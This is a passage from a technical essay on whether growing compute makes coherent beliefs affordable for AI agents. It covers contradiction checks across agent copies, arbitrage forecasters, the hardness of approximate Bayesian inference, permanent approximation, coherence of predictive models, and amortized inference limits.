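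A longer request also takes more compute to answer, whether or not anybody checks it. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia chips in its calculation could produce 20 billion tokens a second for the shortest requests but only 500 million for the longest, a 40-fold drop. One reason is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it, since its compute grows with the square of the length. For very long requests, then, the work of checking pairs would level off as a share of the total, because both grow with the square of the length. Checking triples would still take a growing share. (Attention is no substitute for a check. A model can read two contradictory claims and repeat both.)

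Memory may also become a limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that long conversations strain the fast memory on AI chips, so operators have to move part of the stored context to slower memory. An agent that checks new claims against old ones would have to keep fetching that context back.

### Copies that share a task

Much of the new compute will probably run more agents at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one.

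If the copies work on unrelated things, running more of them adds no checking work per copy. But if they work on the same problem for the same owner, their beliefs have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with 1,000 claims. Checking every pair of claims within each copy takes about 500 million comparisons in total. Checking pairs across copies as well takes about 500 billion. The company has 1,000 times the compute of a single copy but needs a million times as many comparisons.

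Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measured how often contradictions of this kind arise. In one example, four models each estimated the probability that the largest US AI startup to go public in 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no model had information about the other three, and their probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1. A bettor who sold a quarter of a ticket on each sector would collect 0.625, pay out 0.25 and win 0.375 per unit staked.

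Kotawala's main experiment used four kinds of question groups, each connected by a rule: a claim and its negation, two claims and their "and", two claims and their "or", and a list of outcomes of which exactly one happens. Four mid-sized models each answered every question in a group, and a program adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent. The final answer to each question then came from one of the four models, chosen at random, so every remaining contradiction came from mixing the models' answers.

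Of 1,876 mixed groups, contradictions appeared in 94% of the lists, 66% of the negations, 43% of the "or" groups and 33% of the "and" groups. Using four runs of the same model instead of four different ones reduced the average distance from coherence but left between 22% and 60% of it. Identical copies, in other words, also contradict each other. When Kotawala repeated the test on lists with stronger models from the spring of 2026, 97.8% of them still contained a contradiction, but the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. (Kotawala uses the straight-line distance to the nearest coherent set. For a list of *m* outcomes, the guaranteed loss is usually this distance divided by √*m*.)

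Kotawala also proves that, if each claim belongs to one model, coherent models always produce a coherent whole exactly when the rules that cross between models exclude nothing that the models' own rules allow. If the crossing rules exclude nothing more, the nearest coherent answers for the whole are the nearest coherent answers for each model, put side by side. If they do exclude something, some set of answers satisfies every model's own rules but breaks a crossing rule. When each model gives its own part of that set, every model is coherent but the whole is not. For instance, one model might give the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election while another gives the Democrats 60%.

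If every model answered every question, averaging their answers would get around the theorem, because an average of coherent sets of answers is coherent. But with four models this would take four times as many answers, and the questions were divided up to avoid that.

### The price of a repair

Once the rules are known, repair takes almost no compute. For a list whose probabilities add up to too much, the nearest coherent answers usually come from subtracting the same amount from each. In the example of the four sectors, that means taking 0.375 off every probability. Kotawala's program does this in about a millisecond and needs no further calls to a language model. Methods that rely on the models themselves take more compute and mostly work less well:

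| Method | Model calls | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent answers | One per question | Nothing beyond rounding error |
| Have another model reconcile the answers | One per question, plus one | 15% of lists more than 0.05 from coherence |
| Let a planning model question the others | About 4.8 per question | An average distance below 0.01 |
| The same, with a stronger reasoning model | About 6.7 per question | No contradictions in 200 trials |

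Giving the models web search results made the contradictions slightly worse. If compute grows 4.6 times a year, there would be enough to run even the most demanding of these methods after about 15 months.

This is good evidence that repair is feasible for small groups of claims with known rules. But the prediction-market lists had at most eight outcomes, and the program received every rule in advance. In practice, an agent must first find out which of its claims are connected. For 10,000 claims there are about 50 million pairs, so asking a model about every pair would take 5,000 times as many calls as producing the claims. Kotawala suggests a classifier that uses less compute to look for related questions, or output formats in which the planner declares the rules, but leaves open how to find rules in free text.

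How much the repair helps depends a good deal on who uses the answers. On 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, a bettor who divided a stake in proportion to the models' probabilities would have had a typical payoff about 18% higher after the repair. Bettors whose rules already correct for contradictions gained about 0.6%, which Kotawala couldn't distinguish from zero.

The repaired answers were also more accurate, on average, for negations, "and" groups and lists. This is because, if the true probabilities are coherent, moving an incoherent set of answers to the nearest coherent one reduces its squared distance from the truth by at least the square of the distance moved. For the four sectors, the reduction is at least 0.56. Accuracy fell slightly on the "or" groups, though the change could have been due to chance. Kotawala attributes the drop to a few questions whose recorded outcomes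 broke the rule meant to connect them.

### A forecaster that bets against itself

An agent can also look for contradictions by asking itself new questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ArbitrageForecaster, a program that does this. Before answering a question, it writes some logically related ones, gets a probability for each from an ordinary forecaster, and adjusts its answer the way a trader exploiting the contradictions would move a market price.

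Take the forecaster who gave rain 70% and no rain 50%. Paleka and colleagues score forecasts with a logarithmic rule, under which a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The trader picks a probability *r* for rain, and 1 − *r* for no rain, that improves the combined score by the same amount whatever the weather does. If the original probabilities are *p* for rain and *q* for no rain, that gives

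*r* / (1 − *r*) = √[ *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*) / *q* ].

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, *r* is 0.604, and the combined score improves by 0.043 whether or not it rains. Only the combined score is certain to improve. If it rains, 0.604 scores worse on the rain question than the original 0.7 did, but the score on the other question improves by more.

The program may still be inconsistent about negations after this. When asked about no rain, it adjusts its answer against a differently worded question, "is it false that it won't rain?" Suppose the ordinary forecaster gives that question 60%, when it should have given the same 70% as for rain. The program then answers 0.449 for no rain. Its two answers add up to 1.054, down from 1.20, so the guaranteed loss falls from 0.10 to 0.027. If the forecaster had given 70%, the answers would have added up to exactly 1. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues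 expected the method to work best on checks like negation, where a double negative brings back nearly the same sentence.

Success with negations doesn't carry over to other rules, such as the one that links two claims to their conjunction.

One remedy is to repeat the procedure, so that each related question also gets an adjusted answer. The number of forecasts then grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A program that checks one negation and one paraphrase makes three forecasts in one round. Four rounds take 3⁴ = 81 forecasts per question, not counting the calls that write the related questions. A year's 4.6-fold growth in compute would allow about 1.4 more rounds.

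### Checking only what the agent is about to use

The number of forecasts ArbitrageForecaster makes doesn't depend on how much else the forecaster believes, and the same could be true of any agent that checks beliefs only when it is about to act on them. Suppose an agent has a million stored claims, and each decision depends on 20 of them. Checking every pair of stored claims would take 500 billion comparisons. Checking the claims behind one decision takes 190 comparisons, or about a million checks if the agent tests every combination of the 20 claims. At 1,000 decisions a day, even testing every combination takes only about a billion checks a day.

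The number of claims behind each decision then has to stay small, but the total amount the agent knows hardly matters. Extra compute lets the agent make 4.6 times as many fully checked decisions each year, or add two claims to each. People who expect coherence to become affordable can fairly cite this, because a company that uses an AI system to plan deliveries has no reason to pay for a check on the system's beliefs about Roman history.

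Separate decisions can still conflict, however. The forecaster might sell the bettor a ticket...

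## Whether approximation removes the difficulty

An agent that checks only the beliefs behind its next decision saves work, and it could save more by accepting approximate answers. Sometimes this makes a hard problem feasible. But for some questions, finding an approximate answer is as hard as finding the exact one, and approximate answers can contradict each other even when each is close to the truth.

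### Estimates from random runs

The simplest way to approximate is to simulate. In the network of rain, river, road and delivery, the agent simulates rain with probability 0.5, draws the state of the river from the table for that weather, then draws the state of the road, and notes whether the delivery is late. It repeats this many times and uses the share of late deliveries as its estimate. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on random error, 50,000 runs bring the estimate within 0.01 of the exact answer at least 95% of the time. As Kwisthout explains, the number of runs depends only on the accuracy the agent wants, so a high treewidth does not increase it.

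This works even for the puzzle network, where the last claim is that every clause of a formula is true. For a random formula with 300 propositions and 1,290 clauses, practically no run makes that claim true, so the agent estimates its probability as 0, which is almost certainly within 0.01 of the exact answer. The agent can't tell from this estimate whether the formula has a solution, but few decisions depend on the difference between 0 and so small a probability.

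Evidence makes simulation much harder. Suppose the delivery was late and the agent wants the probability that it rained. It can discard every run with an on-time delivery. About 41% of the runs remain, and it rained in 63% of those. With twenty independent pieces of evidence, each as likely as a late delivery, only about one run in 55 million would remain. If the evidence is that every clause of the random formula is true, on average about one run in 10⁷⁵ would remain.

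### When a rough answer is as hard as an exact one

Better methods waste fewer runs, but none can be fast on every network unless NP-hard problems are easy. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard for questions with evidence. According to Huggins's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013), this limit also applies to randomized methods that only have to be right with high probability, unless randomness makes NP-hard problems easy.

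The small formula from earlier shows why:

(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or *c*) and (*a* or not *b* or not *c*)

Suppose a fast method is always off by less than 0.5. The agent can use it to find a solution, taking as evidence that every clause is true:

1. It asks for the probability of *a* and gets 0.2. The exact probability must be below 0.7, so some solution has *a* false. The agent adds "*a* is false" to the evidence.
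2. It asks for the probability of *b* and gets 0.9. The exact probability must be above 0.4, so some solution has *a* false and *b* true. The agent adds "*b* is true".
3. It asks for the probability of *c* and gets 0.3. The exact probability must be below 0.8, so some solution also has *c* false.

The exact probabilities were 0.6, 0.5 and 0, so all three estimates were far off, yet the agent still found a solution. A formula with 300 propositions takes 300 questions. If the formula has no solution, the agent ends up with values that break a clause, which it can check quickly. Kwisthout notes that Dagum and Luby's proof holds even with only one observed claim and at most three arrows into any claim.

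Estimating how many solutions a problem has can be hard even when finding one is trivial, as Roth (1993) showed in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* for formulas without any "not". Suppose a host has 40 families to invite, and some pairs of families refuse to meet, so at least one family from each such pair must stay away. An empty guest list is acceptable, so finding one is easy. Estimating the number of acceptable lists is much harder. If each family has 50 members, any of whom may come, then inviting one more compatible family multiplies the number of possible lists by about 10¹⁵. There are only about 10¹² ways to choose which families come, so the lists with the most families far outnumber the rest. Even a rough estimate of the total is therefore enough to work out how many families can come at once, which is an NP-hard problem in general.

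Approximation doesn't make checking for contradictions easier in general either. In *On the Complexity of Statistical Reasoning*, Kilian and Naor considered lists of yes/no claims with stated probabilities for each pair. They proved that it is NP-hard to tell lists with consistent probabilities from lists in which at least one probability must be wrong by some fixed amount. By Andrews and Sarkar's theorem, the smallest such error is the guaranteed loss. So even telling whether an agent's guaranteed loss is zero or substantial is NP-hard.

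### Inputs that are easy to approximate

Many cognitive scientists describe the mind as a machine for probabilistic inference. When critics object that this would take too much computation, a common reply is that the brain approximates. In a 2011 letter, *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij answer that approximation alone can't guarantee that the computation is feasible. Their example is finding the most probable explanation of some observations. This is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation that comes close to it in probability. Even finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold is NP-hard, whatever the threshold.

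Researchers who run sampling programs often find them fast and accurate. According to the letter, this is because the programs do well on inputs with a property that makes the problem tractable, such as low treewidth. An exact method would also be feasible on low-treewidth inputs. The computation is feasible because the inputs are restricted, so people who rely on it should state the restriction and explain why real inputs satisfy it.

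That seems right about guarantees, for AI systems as much as for brains. But it would rule out approximation as a way around the difficulty only if every input that is easy to approximate were also easy to solve exactly. In the known results that Kwisthout later collected, the restrictions that make approximation feasible are quite different from a limit on treewidth.

Dagum and Luby found one of these restrictions in 1997. It concerns the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability that a claim's table gives it. A late delivery has a probability of 0.9 if the road is closed and 0.2 if it is open, so its ratio is 4.5. The ratio for an on-time delivery is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Sampling gives a good estimate in polynomial time if there are only a few observed claims and the ratios are limited for both those claims and the claim in question.

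Weighted runs show why both limits matter. The agent fixes the delivery as late, simulates everything else, and gives each run a weight of 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the road, instead of discarding runs. No run counts more than 4.5 times as much as another, so every run contributes to the estimate. With twenty such pieces of evidence, the weights could differ by a factor of about 10¹³, and a few runs could determine the estimate.

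Huggins concludes that near-certainty is what makes inference hard. The clause tables in the puzzle network contain only 0s and 1s, so the ratios between their entries are infinite. The rules that tie beliefs together, such as the one linking two claims to their "and", are also tables of 0s and 1s, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that asks about such a combination or learns that it is true. The guarantee also covers only the probability of a claim, not the search for the most probable explanation. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi proved that this search stays NP-hard, even approximately, when every probability in the network lies between, say, 0.49 and 0.51.

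An agent can also use a satisfiability solver for part of the work. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, propose a looser version of inference that bounds the error and is efficient in practice if the agent has a fast solver for NP problems. The difficulty would then depend on how hard typical satisfiability problems are.

### Approximating the permanent

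The agent with two photographs of the same road needs a sum over all the ways to match the cars, the permanent of its table of scores. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, in *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for the Permanent of a Matrix with Nonnegative Entries*, give a randomized method that gets as close as you like in polynomial time, for any table without negative numbers. It wanders from one matching to another:

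1. Start with a matching that pairs every car.
2. Break up a random pair, which leaves one car unmatched in each picture.
3. Pick a random car. If it is one of the unmatched cars, pair the two of them. Otherwise, take its partner away and give it to an unmatched car, if the partner is in the other picture from that car.
4. Accept or refuse each change with a probability that depends on the weights of the old and new matchings.

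After enough steps, the starting point no longer matters, and the walk visits complete matchings in proportion to their weights. In the example with three cars, car 1 is paired with car A in about 82% of the matchings the walk visits, which agrees with the exact answer of 40/49.

In an earlier version of the walk, matchings with two unmatched cars could vastly outnumber the complete ones, so the walk would almost never reach a complete matching. Jerrum and colleagues fixed this by adjusting the weights so that each choice of two unmatched cars comes up about as often as all the complete matchings do combined. With 20 cars there are 400 such choices, so the walk spends about one step in 401 at a complete matching.

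Their method takes about *n*¹⁰ steps, ignoring smaller factors. Lyons reports a later improvement to about *n*⁷ in *Polynomial-Time Approximation of the Permanent*. For 300 cars, the improved method takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, compared with 10⁹⁰ or more for the exact method. For 20 cars, the exact method takes fewer steps.

Lyons also explains why the trick works for matchings and not for logical formulas. An estimate with a small relative error can distinguish zero from any other number. Estimating the number of solutions to a formula would therefore reveal whether it has any, which is the original NP-hard problem. Finding out whether a complete matching exists is easy, so an estimate of the number of matchings gives away nothing hard. (With negative numbers in the table, a fast approximation would also yield the exact permanent. Match scores are never negative.)

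### A prediction and its own average future

Approximate answers can be coherent. A fixed set of simulated runs defines a probability distribution, so the probabilities an agent computes from it are coherent. They stay coherent if the agent learns by reweighting the same runs. But after enough evidence, only a few runs carry much weight, and the agent has to draw new ones or update in some other way. Most machine-learning models don't update by exact conditioning.

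Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, study what happens to coherence then. Their condition is that a model's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after an update, weighted by how likely the model thinks each piece of news is:

*P*(*y*) = Σ over *z* of *P*(*z*) × *P*(*y* after updating on *z*).

Suppose an agent gives a late delivery a probability of 0.41 today and will learn tomorrow whether it is raining, which it considers 50% likely. Exact updating would give 0.515 if it rains and 0.305 if it doesn't, which average 0.41. If the agent's approximate updating gives 0.55 and 0.35 instead, the average is 0.45, so its prediction today differs from the one it expects to make tomorrow. The gap *D* is the largest difference between these predictions in the probability of any event (their total variation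 distance), which here is 0.04.

A bookmaker can turn this gap into a certain profit. The agent currently gives an on-time delivery 0.59, but it expects to give it 0.55 on average tomorrow:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Today, the agent buys a ticket that pays 1 if the delivery is on time | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Today, it sells a promise to pay tomorrow's price of that ticket | +0.55 | +0.55 |
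| Tomorrow, it keeps the promise | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Tomorrow, it sells the same kind of ticket at the new price | +0.45 | +0.65 |
| Payouts on the two tickets | cancel | cancel |
| Agent's total | −0.04 | −0.04 |

Reason and colleagues require that the agent can always pay the most it might owe on what it has sold, which limits the size of the bets. Under that rule, they prove that the largest sure loss is

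*D* / (1 + *D*)

of the agent's wealth, or 3.8% in this example. As with the earlier Dutch book against a planned change of mind, the bookmaker has to know how the agent updates, but anyone with a copy of the model can find that out by running it.

### Measuring the gap

*D* is hard to estimate from samples, so Reason and colleagues also define an incoherence ratio. They draw some news from the model's own predictions, let the model update on it, record how far the prediction moves, and repeat. The systematic part of the movement is its average over all the news, and the rest varies with the news. The ratio is the squared size of the systematic part divided by the average squared size of the rest, so it is 0 for a coherent model. In the delivery example, the average new prediction differs from the original by 0.04, and each new prediction is 0.10 from that average, so the ratio is 0.04² /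 0.10² = 0.16.

Measuring this ratio takes no outside data, but the ratio can rank models only on the same problem. More random noise in an update lowers the ratio even if *D* stays the same, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the sure loss is small.

To see whether incoherence shrinks as an approximation improves, Reason and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Exact calculation takes time that grows with the cube of the number of data points, so practitioners often summarize the data with a smaller number of points. The exact model in this experiment saw 24 points on a curve and then 8 more. Two sparse models started from the same summary, one keeping its summary points when the new data arrived and the other choosing new ones:

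| Summary points | Ratio, points kept | Ratio, points chosen again |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.124 | 1.16 |
| 14 | 0.066 | 0.45 |
| 18 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.0022 |
| 24 | 0.012 | 0.000005 |

Incoherence fell in both columns as the approximation became finer. It levelled off when the model kept its old points, because those points can't represent the new data well, however many there are. Choosing new points fixed this, at least when the summary had enough of them. With only 14 points, the model that chose new ones was about seven times as incoherent as the model that kept its old ones, but slightly more accurate after the update. The ratio measures disagreement between two predictions and doesn't identify which one is wrong.

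### Accurate models that are not coherent

On eight ordinary datasets, such as credit records and the strength of concrete, the exact methods had ratios of practically zero. The other models varied a great deal. These are the figures for some of them on the five datasets in which the task was to sort cases into classes:

| Model | Median incoherence ratio | Median rank for accuracy, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
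| Logistic regression, exact updating | 0.000 | 4 |
| Logistic regression, approximated by a bell curve | 0.004 | 4 |
| TabPFN, without its preprocessing | 0.071 | 2 |
| TabPFN, standard preprocessing | 0.126 | 2 |
| CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 0.273 | 6 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.883 | 8 |

TabPFN is a neural network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of data. One version or the other was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets, but on every classification dataset its ratio was at least ten times that of the bell-curve approximation. Redoing the preprocessing for each update changed TabPFN's ratio by up to a factor of six but hardly changed its accuracy.

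BART, a method that samples sets of decision trees, had a median ratio of 0.71 on the three datasets with numerical outcomes. Reason and colleagues attribute most of this incoherence to sampling error. On two of those datasets, BART's 100 samples carried about as much information as two independent ones. More compute alone would probably make BART more coherent, because it would allow a longer run. TabPFN's incoherence looks harder to remove. Reason and colleagues say that making an accurate model exactly coherent is currently intractable.

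### Two rules that should agree

Incoherence can also lead to bad decisions without a bookmaker. Suppose a model has to choose the next observation that will reduce its uncertainty the most. One rule compares its expected uncertainty after the observation with its current uncertainty. Another uses the uncertainty of its average future prediction as the baseline instead. The two baselines are the same for a coherent model, so people use the rules interchangeably.

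The rules based on current and future uncertainty differ when the model is incoherent. The current-based rule scores an observation higher if the model's average prediction becomes more certain after it, even if the extra certainty comes from a faulty update rather than from the observation. Reason and colleagues show this with a straight line fitted to five points whose inputs lie between 4 and 6. The data tie the line's slope closely to its height at zero, but the common mean-field approximation treats the two as independent. For improving the prediction at 3.5, exact calculation ranks a new observation at 2 above one at 16. With the mean-field model, the future-based rule gives the same ranking, but the current-based rule reverses it.

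In a larger experiment, mean-field models started with 25 observations and chose 100 more, one at a time. Reason and colleagues compared their predictions with those of the same model after exact calculation had chosen the observations. They report the difference in log loss, which penalizes a model for giving little probability to what happens. They also tried correcting the current prediction so that it was coherent for updates on a random part of the pool of possible observations:

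| How the model chose | Extra log loss |
|---|---|
| Current-based rule | 0.270 |
| At random | 0.156 |
| Current-based rule, coherent over 5% of the pool | 0.054 |
| Current-based rule, coherent over 10% of the pool | 0.014 |
| Future-based rule | 0.008 |
| Current-based rule, coherent over the whole pool | 0.002 |

A loss of 0.270 means the model gave the actual outcome about 24% less probability, on a typical observation, than it would have with well-chosen data. Choosing data at random would have been better. With the other baseline, the same model and data did almost as well as exact calculation. Correcting a tenth of the pool removed 95% of the damage.

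Changing the baseline isn't always enough. When Reason and colleagues made the observations much less noisy, the mean-field model's uncertainty estimates became badly wrong. The future-based rule then did no better than random choice, but correcting the prediction over 5% of the pool still came close to exact calculation.

### What a disagreement costs

The last experiment used eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial classification problems. Each model had to pick one of ten batches of data. The current-based and future-based rules picked different batches on 26% to 80% of the decisions, depending on the model. They never differed for an exact model. Four of the eight show the pattern:

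| Model | Incoherence ratio | Decisions on which the rules differ | Average cost of a difference | Model's error before the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer (incTNP) | 0.010 | 26% | 0.0035 | 0.168 |
| Network with random weights (Bayes by backprop) | 0.010 | 80% | 0.030 | 0.362 |
| Network with a bell-curve approximation | 0.047 | 38% | 0.027 | 0.269 |
| Network with random dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.056 | 0.478 |

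The first two models are equally incoherent, yet a disagreement causes almost nine times as much loss for one as for the other. Across all disagreements, the loss had almost no correlation with the incoherence ratio (0.01) and a weak one with the model's error (0.21). Across the eight models' averages, the correlation was 0.24 with the incoherence ratio and 0.90 with error. These last two figures are rough because there are only eight models, but the difference between them is large.

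The ratio predicted how much incoherence distorted the scores of the different batches. Whether the distortion changes the choice depends on how close the scores of the best two batches are, and whether a changed choice does harm depends on how good the model's beliefs are. The current-based rule made the better choice in 37% to 49% of the disagreements.

The average loss over all decisions, including those where the rules led to the same choice, was between 0.5% and 7% of the model's error before the update. An agent with spare compute would probably gain more on these problems from a more accurate model than from a more coherent one.

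### Repairs that are worth making

Whether approximation removes the difficulty with the cost ratio depends on which repair the agent uses. Replacing the current-based rule with another takes little compute. The future-based rule is often too hard to calculate, but a third rule, which measures how far each observation would move the current prediction, is easier and differed from the future-based rule on only 1% to 20% of the decisions. Partially correcting the model's predictions recovered most of the loss in the regression experiment, though nobody has shown that this works for larger models. Making an accurate model like TabPFN fully coherent is not currently feasible, and it would bring little benefit on most of these problems.

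Measuring the gap also takes compute. Reason and colleagues updated most of the models 500 times on each of ten splits of the ordinary datasets. They tested TabPFN on only one split, with 128 updates, because of the compute required. An agent that checked its coherence this way before every decision would use far more compute for checking than for deciding.

These results favor tolerating a good deal of incoherence, but the experiments omit some reasons for removing it. No one was betting against the models. A bookmaker who knows how a model updates can win up to *D* / (1 + *D*) of the model's wealth however accurate the model is, so with a capable opponent the loss would depend on *D* again. Each decision also involved only one update. Reason and colleagues expect that the effects may compound over longer sequences of decisions, such as those an agent might make while working on a project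 for weeks.

A better test would give long tasks to a series of models of the same kind, each with more compute than the last, with and without an opponent who can run copies of them. It would record the cost ratio of the next repair for each model. If that ratio falls as compute grows, approximation is making coherence affordable. It would also help to know how much evidence real agents condition on and how many of their beliefs are near-certain, since Dagum and Luby's guarantee depends on both.

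## Whether training can pay the cost in advance

Checking, repairing and approximating all use compute when an agent needs an answer. An agent that faces millions of questions about the same kind of world could do most of this work once, in advance. AI companies already build language models in roughly this way, because training takes an enormous amount of compute and each answer afterwards takes very little. If training could produce a model whose quick answers were already coherent with one another, the compute for enforcing coherence would be spent only once, and it would shrink relative to the compute spent on answering with every question.

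### Learning to answer in one pass

In the network of rain, river, road and delivery, simulating a day forwards takes a few random draws. Working backwards from a late delivery to the weather takes more, and with many claims and a lot of evidence it can become intractable. Amortized inference uses the easy direction to train a neural network for the hard one:

1. Simulate a day: rain, river, road, delivery.
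2. Show the network some of the results, such as a late delivery, and hide another, such as the weather.
3. Have the network give a probability for the hidden result, with a larger penalty the less probability it gave to what happened.
4. Repeat for a great many simulated days, varying what the network sees.
5. When a real question comes, run the trained network once.

Training the network doesn't require anyone to know the right answers in advance. About 63% of the simulated days with a late delivery had rain, so the network's average logarithmic penalty is lowest when it answers 0.63, which is also the exact probability.

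Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used this idea to turn the arrows of a network round, so that small learned tables lead from observations back to causes. For the delivery, the reversed tables would hold these numbers:

| If the agent knows | Then it gives | A probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | Closed road | 0.66 |
| Closed road | High river | 0.80 |
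| Open road | High river | 0.23 |
| High river | Heavy rain | 0.875 |
| Low river | Heavy rain | 0.25 |

An agent that learns of a late delivery can use these tables to sample the road, then the river, then the weather. Every run agrees with the evidence, whereas forward simulation had to discard 59% of its runs.

People seem to reuse inferences too. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, told 146 people about a hierarchy of officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. The general defects with probability 0.5, and any other officer defects with probability 0.7 if the officer's superior does and 0.3 if not. If both subordinates of a middle-ranking officer defect, that officer has defected with probability 0.84. Somebody who has worked this out can use it to answer a harder question, whether the general has defected, without working it out again. People's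 answers to the two questions were correlated (0.28) when the easier one came first, but not significantly when it came later. In another experiment, people who had already seen the easier question were also quicker on the harder one.

Reuse probably helps coherence as well as speed, because an answer built from an earlier one is less likely to contradict it. But Gershman and Goodman note that storing every inference may take too much memory, so an agent has to choose which to keep.

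Prior-fitted networks apply the same method to learning from data. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) start with a prior, a probability distribution over the patterns that data might follow. They draw a pattern, draw a small dataset from it, hide one label, and train a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict that label from the rest. After training on many of these artificial datasets, the transformer takes in a real one and makes predictions in a single pass.

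Müller and colleagues prove that the average penalty in training equals the network's average distance from the exact Bayesian answer, plus a constant. Lowering the penalty therefore moves the network's answers closer to the exact ones. If a network reached the minimum, all its predictions would come from a single distribution, so it would be coherent without checking its predictions for consistency.

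In one test, with a model that has no exact solution, their network was more than 200 times as fast as the usual method of fitting and 1,000 to 8,000 times as fast as a leading sampling method. Its answers were also closer to the correct ones. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the gain as moving the compute from test time to a single pretraining phase, which any number of later tasks can share. Suppose the older method takes 1 unit of compute per question, the network takes 1/200, and training takes a million units. Training has then paid for itself after

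1,000,000 / (1 − 0.005) ≈ 1,005,000 questions.

### The amortization gap

Real networks don't reach the minimum. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the shortfall in models that explain an image by hidden variables. An encoder network looks at the image and, in one pass, gives a distribution over those variables, usually a simple bell curve. The exact distribution may have another shape, so even the best bell curve misses it. That loss is the approximation gap. The encoder may also choose a worse bell curve than the best one, and the further loss is the amortization gap. To separate the two, Cremer and colleagues set the encoder aside and searched for the best curve for each image individually. The table gives the gaps in nats, where 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability:

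| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Small photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

As the images got harder, the amortization gap's share of the total rose from about half to nearly three quarters. A larger encoder cut the amortization gap by 17% on the digit images and 27% on the clothing images, so more training compute helps, but two network sizes are too few to tell how fast the gap shrinks as compute grows.

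An agent can also treat the network's answer as a first guess and refine it for the question at hand, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) suggests. This shrinks the gap but uses some of the compute that training was supposed to save.

The gap leads to contradictions when errors on related questions don't match. A network's prediction today can then differ from the average of its predictions after new information arrives. Reason and colleagues measured this kind of incoherence and found it even in TabPFN, a prior-fitted network that was one of the most accurate models in their tests.

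### What no amount of training can store

If most complexity theorists are right, some questions will remain too hard for a model however long it is trained. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, consider texts, written in 0s and 1s, that consist of a logical formula followed by one of its solutions. Checking that the solution satisfies the formula is easy, but predicting the text's next symbol can be very hard.

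Take the small formula again:

(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or *c*) and (*a* or not *b* or not *c*)

Its solutions, as values of *a*, *b* and *c*, are 001, 010, 100, 101 and 111. If all five are equally likely, the next symbol after the formula is a 1 with probability 3/5. Now take any formula *F* and build a longer one with a switch in front:

either the switch is off and every proposition is false, or the switch is on and *F* is true.

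This formula always has exactly one solution with the switch off. If *F* has *k* solutions, the switch is on with probability *k* / (*k* + 1), which is 0 if *F* has no solutions and at least 1/2 otherwise. A model that could estimate this probability to within 0.2 would solve every satisfiability problem in a single pass. Lin and colleagues' proof uses a formula of this kind.

A company can use as much compute as it likes to train a model before the first question arrives, but the trained model has a bounded size and must answer quickly. The complexity class P/poly describes this situation. It contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time when it is given a string of advice for each input length. Finding the advice may take unlimited compute, and the advice may even be something that no program could calculate, but its length can grow only polynomially with the length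 of the input. The weights of a trained model are advice in this sense.

Lin and colleagues prove that if NP is not contained in P/poly, no fast model whose size grows polynomially can give the right next-symbol probabilities for all these texts. Such a model can't even give positive probability to all the possible texts and only those. These limits hold even if the model can make random choices and its probabilities can be off by any constant factor.

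If NP were inside P/poly, a hierarchy of complexity classes that most researchers believe to be distinct would collapse to its second level. The new algorithms for 3-SAT don't threaten the assumption that NP is not inside P/poly, because their running times still grow faster than any polynomial. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the same assumption for their theorem on treewidth, so the theorem holds even with advice strings, as Lin and colleagues point out. If the treewidth kept growing, a company could use unlimited compute to train a separate model for each network shape, and the models would still not all be fast and of manageable size.

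Marco Cadoli and colleagues found similar limits in knowledge compilation, which studies whether an agent can translate a fixed set of beliefs into a form that lets it answer every later question quickly. The difficulty arises because one fixed set of beliefs can encode every formula of a given size. With 300 propositions, there are about 36 million possible clauses of three. Suppose an agent has a tag for each clause and believes only that if a tag is on, its clause is true. These beliefs are consistent, since all the tags could be off. But to decide whether a particular 1,290 tags can be on together, the agent must decide whether the corresponding 1,290 clauses can all be true together. If a compiled version of polynomial size let the agent answer all such questions quickly, NP would be contained in P/poly.

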